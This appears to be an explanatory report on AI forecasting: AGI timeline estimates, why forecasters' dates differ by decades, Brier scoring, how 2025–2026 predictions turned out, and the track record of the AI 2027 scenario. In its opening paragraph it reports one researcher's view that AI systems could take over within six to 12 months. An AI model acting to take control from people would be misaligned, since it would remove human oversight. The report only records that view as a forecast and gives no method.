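METR's assessment also changed the views of some people outside the companies. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had stressed AI's inability to learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

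Others expect a much longer wait. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who believes that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, said in October 2024 that reaching that level would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Median of 2047 |
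| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI under the platform's own criteria | Median of about 2033 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel-level AI in several fields | One to two years |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 40% by 2050 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
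| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Slightly under 50% in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

### Why the dates differ by decades

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to do AI research, and it can exist inside one company before the public hears of it. LEAP's AGI has to be on the market, beat professionals in every non-physical occupation and convince most of a panel.

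How much the definition of AGI affects the forecast date depends on how much someone expects AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to build better systems so quickly that AI capable of all digital work would soon follow. The two milestones might then be months apart. Someone who expects a shortage of new ideas or chips could accept a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still expect AGI decades later.

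The age of a forecast also matters. Respondents to the last AI Impacts survey had never seen a reasoning model, and LEAP's experts answered six months before METR's assessment. But LEAP's panelists have changed their views slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. METR's findings may have shifted their views further, but they would have to change them far more than they ever have to close a gap of more than 20 years.

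LEAP's other answers suggest that experts expect a bottleneck. The median expert predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. But the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. That is only 1.2 more doublings, so each would take about two and a half years or more. They may have expected chips, money or training methods to hold progress back, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

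Disagreement about feedback can separate two forecasters' medians by decades even when they agree on everything else. Suppose they both think AGI will arrive by the end of 2028 if the feedback is strong, and consider every year from 2030 to 2079 equally likely if it is weak.

| Chance that feedback is strong | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| 60% | By the end of 2028 |
| 45% | 2034 |
| 20% | 2048 |
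| 10% | 2052 |

A forecaster who raises their probability from 20% to 60% after reading METR's assessment moves their median date about 20 years earlier, even if they don't change their view of what happens in either case.

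## How earlier forecasts turned out

Many people who forecast AGI for dates such as 2050 also predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and mathematical results for 2025 and 2026. Nobody can check the AGI forecasts yet, but the outcomes of many of the nearer-term ones are now known.

### How to score a forecast

A common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The score is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If it rains on 70% of such days, the forecaster's average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who always said 100% would average 0.30, so forecasters do best when they give the probability they believe.

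When the answer is a number, such as a benchmark score, forecasters often give a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing it. Over many questions, about 80% of a good forecaster's ranges should contain the true value.

A single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Someone who gives a 7% chance to each of 50 unrelated events should expect three or four of them to occur. Many misses can also come from one mistake. Most forecasts about AI in 2026 depended on whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, which nobody knew in early 2025, so a forecaster who misjudged that could be wrong on many questions at once.

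### What came sooner than expected

Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their predictions with the outcomes. The expert panel LEAP has asked for forecasts about later dates. In October 2026, Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, compared several groups' forecasts with the outcomes.

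| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | $16 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054 | September 2026 |
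| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, another programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | An 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8 |

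As a group, the AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, but partly by luck, because those who answered before OpenAI announced o3 guessed far too low and those who answered afterwards guessed somewhat too high. On the survey's five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the respondents' 80% confidence ranges contained the true value, compared with only 58% on revenue. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

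LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon looked too low almost immediately. The medians for experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 3.5 hours, about twice the record as of April 20, when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd says AI had already reached three hours in April. If so, many panelists were wrong about both what AI could do at the time and how fast it would improve.

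The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would take about 30 years to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 21 months after the survey.

Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. Todd had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

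### Who came closest

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

Three of Todd's formal forecasts on the panel had ranges that contained the outcome or still might, and two were far too low. Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025, Todd chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but progress followed the faster one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They follow an S-shaped curve, where going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

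The best score on FrontierMath was 2% shortly before the end of 2024 and about 40% a year later. On the logistic curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same gain in ability during 2026 would raise the score to 96%, which is very close to what happened. But o3 scored 24% in December 2024, and the same calculation from that baseline gives only 58% for the end of 2026. Moving the baseline by a few weeks changes the forecast by almost 40 points, so the right extrapolation is much easier to pick in hindsight.

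Todd's ranking of the groups may not hold for other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate in their 2022 forecasts on short-run questions, and that neither group beat simple algorithms. In LEAP's 2026 survey, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did.

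### How the choice of cases affects the result

Todd published the comparison on October 24, more than two months before the end of 2026. Record scores never fall and the companies' revenue had been growing quickly, so a check that early could show that a year-end forecast was too low, but usually not that it was too high. For example, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but October was too early to count it as a miss.

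Long-range forecasts have the same problem. Advances in AI could show at any time that the 2054 date was too late, but nobody could know it was too early until 2054.

Todd also had a position to defend. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics dismissed this as company hype. A finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress helps Todd's case, although Todd reports personal forecasting errors in detail.

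Choosing cases differently gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of what it calls the "loudest public predictions". By August 15, its editors had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Loud predictions tend to be bold and have early dates, so the first to come due are often those that were too optimistic.

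### What came later, or hardly at all

Three of the Ledger's four misses came from company leaders:

- Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code in 2025
- Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Amodei's forecast fits Todd's rule about short delays quite well. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, though probably few other companies relied on AI so heavily. Altman's forecast is harder to judge. Programmers did adopt agents in 2025, and Anthropic's coding agent was earning $500 million a year by September, but most other occupations hardly changed. The fourth miss came from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

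Some outside researchers had also thought faster progress was plausible. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that a 50% time horizon of eight hours might arrive by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about three and a half hours. Forecasters sometimes overestimated progress even on benchmarks, as the AI Digest respondents did for SWE-bench Verified.

AI has had little effect on the wider economy so far. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. So forecasters who underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve could still overestimate how much the public would care.

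### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted each stage of its scenario in detail. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised this estimate to roughly 70–90%. The scenario was about 16 months old by then, so events were two to five months behind it.

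This is a good result for such an aggressive forecast. The forecasters' median dates for AGI were later than 2027, which roughly implied that progress would fall somewhat behind the scenario.

However, the figure depends on how the forecasters combine their predictions. In February they first averaged within categories, such as benchmarks and revenue, which gave 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures, so they don't seem to have chosen the method to flatter their scenario.

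Individual predictions also differed widely from the average. *AI 2027* overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, predicting 85% when it was 74.5%. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would have $38 billion annualised in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Its authors say their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI. *AI 2027* also predicted that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened.

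Second Thoughts, a blog, objects that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of how useful AI is. Progress on AI's help with research, which drives the whole scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, which depends on customers finding AI useful, had since passed the prediction.

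METR's assessment of Anthropic then reversed the result for AI's help with research. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. In a model of the scenario, AI doesn't reach that level until April 2027. AI's contribution would have gone from far behind schedule in February to about five months ahead in November, which is a remarkable change. AI may have become that much more useful, or the two estimates may measure its help too differently to compare.

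### A forecast of less than 4%

The forecasters who inferred the 1.7-fold speed-up had been seriously wrong about it in their earlier forecast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their AI Futures Model gave it less than a 4% chance.

This is stronger evidence against the model than an ordinary miss. Suppose the model gave such a speed-up a 4% chance, and someone was 90% confident in the model but thought the chance was 40% if the model was wrong. After seeing the speed-up, their confidence in the model should fall to about 47%, because 0.9 × 0.04 is slightly less than 0.1 × 0.4.

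Lifland and colleagues considered whether they had given the model the wrong parameter values or the wrong structure. They call this analysis highly preliminary and have no firm answer, but their August update contains some clues. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the update, noted that nobody had updated the model's data on inputs such as computing power since December 2025, and that spending now looked likely to grow faster. He also mentioned rumours of untapped gains from pretraining that might push progress in 2026 above the trend.

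In their model, the forecasters also assumed that frontier capability was growing by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This was reasonable for public models, but Anthropic's own index, which includes unreleased models, was rising about twice as fast. The forecasters may therefore have missed an acceleration that had already begun inside the company.

Alternatively, the model may have been right and the 1.7-fold estimate wrong, as that estimate rests partly on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that a speed-up of about 1.6-fold would require AI to make each researcher about seven times as fast. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models, which is hard to believe.

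OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast with the current models, which would speed up overall progress by about 10–12%. The question excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the full effect of AI is larger, as Tadepalli also expects. But if the full effect is close to this figure, the August model had little or no error.

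### From near-term accuracy to AGI dates

Many people take the underestimates as a reason to expect AGI sooner than the experts say. Their argument has four premises:

1. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.
2. They are still making the same mistake.
3. Their AGI dates depend on the same expectations as their near-term forecasts.
4. The size of the near-term errors shows how much earlier AGI will arrive.

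The evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of change is good for mathematics and revenue and fairly good for benchmarks, even allowing for how the cases were chosen. Low expectations for AI's effect on the economy, however, were right. LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to outdo professionals at almost all of their non-physical work, so forecasts about jobs may be as relevant to AGI as forecasts about test scores.

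Forecasters may no longer be making the same mistake. Todd corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and has been more accurate since. Researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress, either. About six years before ChatGPT, 352 AI experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found their forecasts "just right" overall. However, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks, so the bias on benchmarks, at least, is not new.

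Skilled forecasters can also repeat the mistake of underestimating progress and then overcorrect. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of 421 people in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains why this already seemed much too low in February, when METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours. If agents can now complete tasks that take people about a 40-hour working week, the time horizon is at the top of the January range, and the new guess may be too high.

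The AI Digest survey is the best test of whether the dates people predict for AGI depend on their near-term expectations. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Those who expected a longer wait were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. So a year of benchmark results gave no reason to trust either group's AGI dates more.

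Two people can predict the same benchmark scores and disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take several decades. Tadepalli makes a similar point about METR's assessment, which is evidence that AI speeds up AI research. People who predict a late date for AGI usually expect the delay to come after that speedup, for example because developers lack data from other kinds of work, so faster AI research alone gives them little reason to change their minds.

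The near-term errors also don't show how far to move an AGI date. The mathematical result arrived about 17 times sooner than researchers expected. If LEAP's experts were wrong by the same factor, their median date for AGI would move from 2050 to autumn 2027. But *AI 2027* forecast slightly faster progress than occurred, and correcting for that would make its dates later. Applying Todd's rule for company leaders to Amodei's January 2026 forecast of "one to two years" widens it to one to six years, or 2027 to early 2032.

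Near-term results are more useful for judging a late AGI date when that date depends on a specific prediction about the next few years. LEAP's median expert expected agents to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours only in 2030. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon was at most about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If the ratio is still about one to five and the best agents now have a 50% horizon of a working week, their 80% horizon has already reached eight hours, about four years earlier than the median expert expected. Anyone who expects AGI around 2050 because they thought progress on long tasks would stall in the late 2020s therefore has good reason to move that date earlier. Someone who expects the delay to come from agents' poor judgment or a lack of data outside programming has much less reason to.
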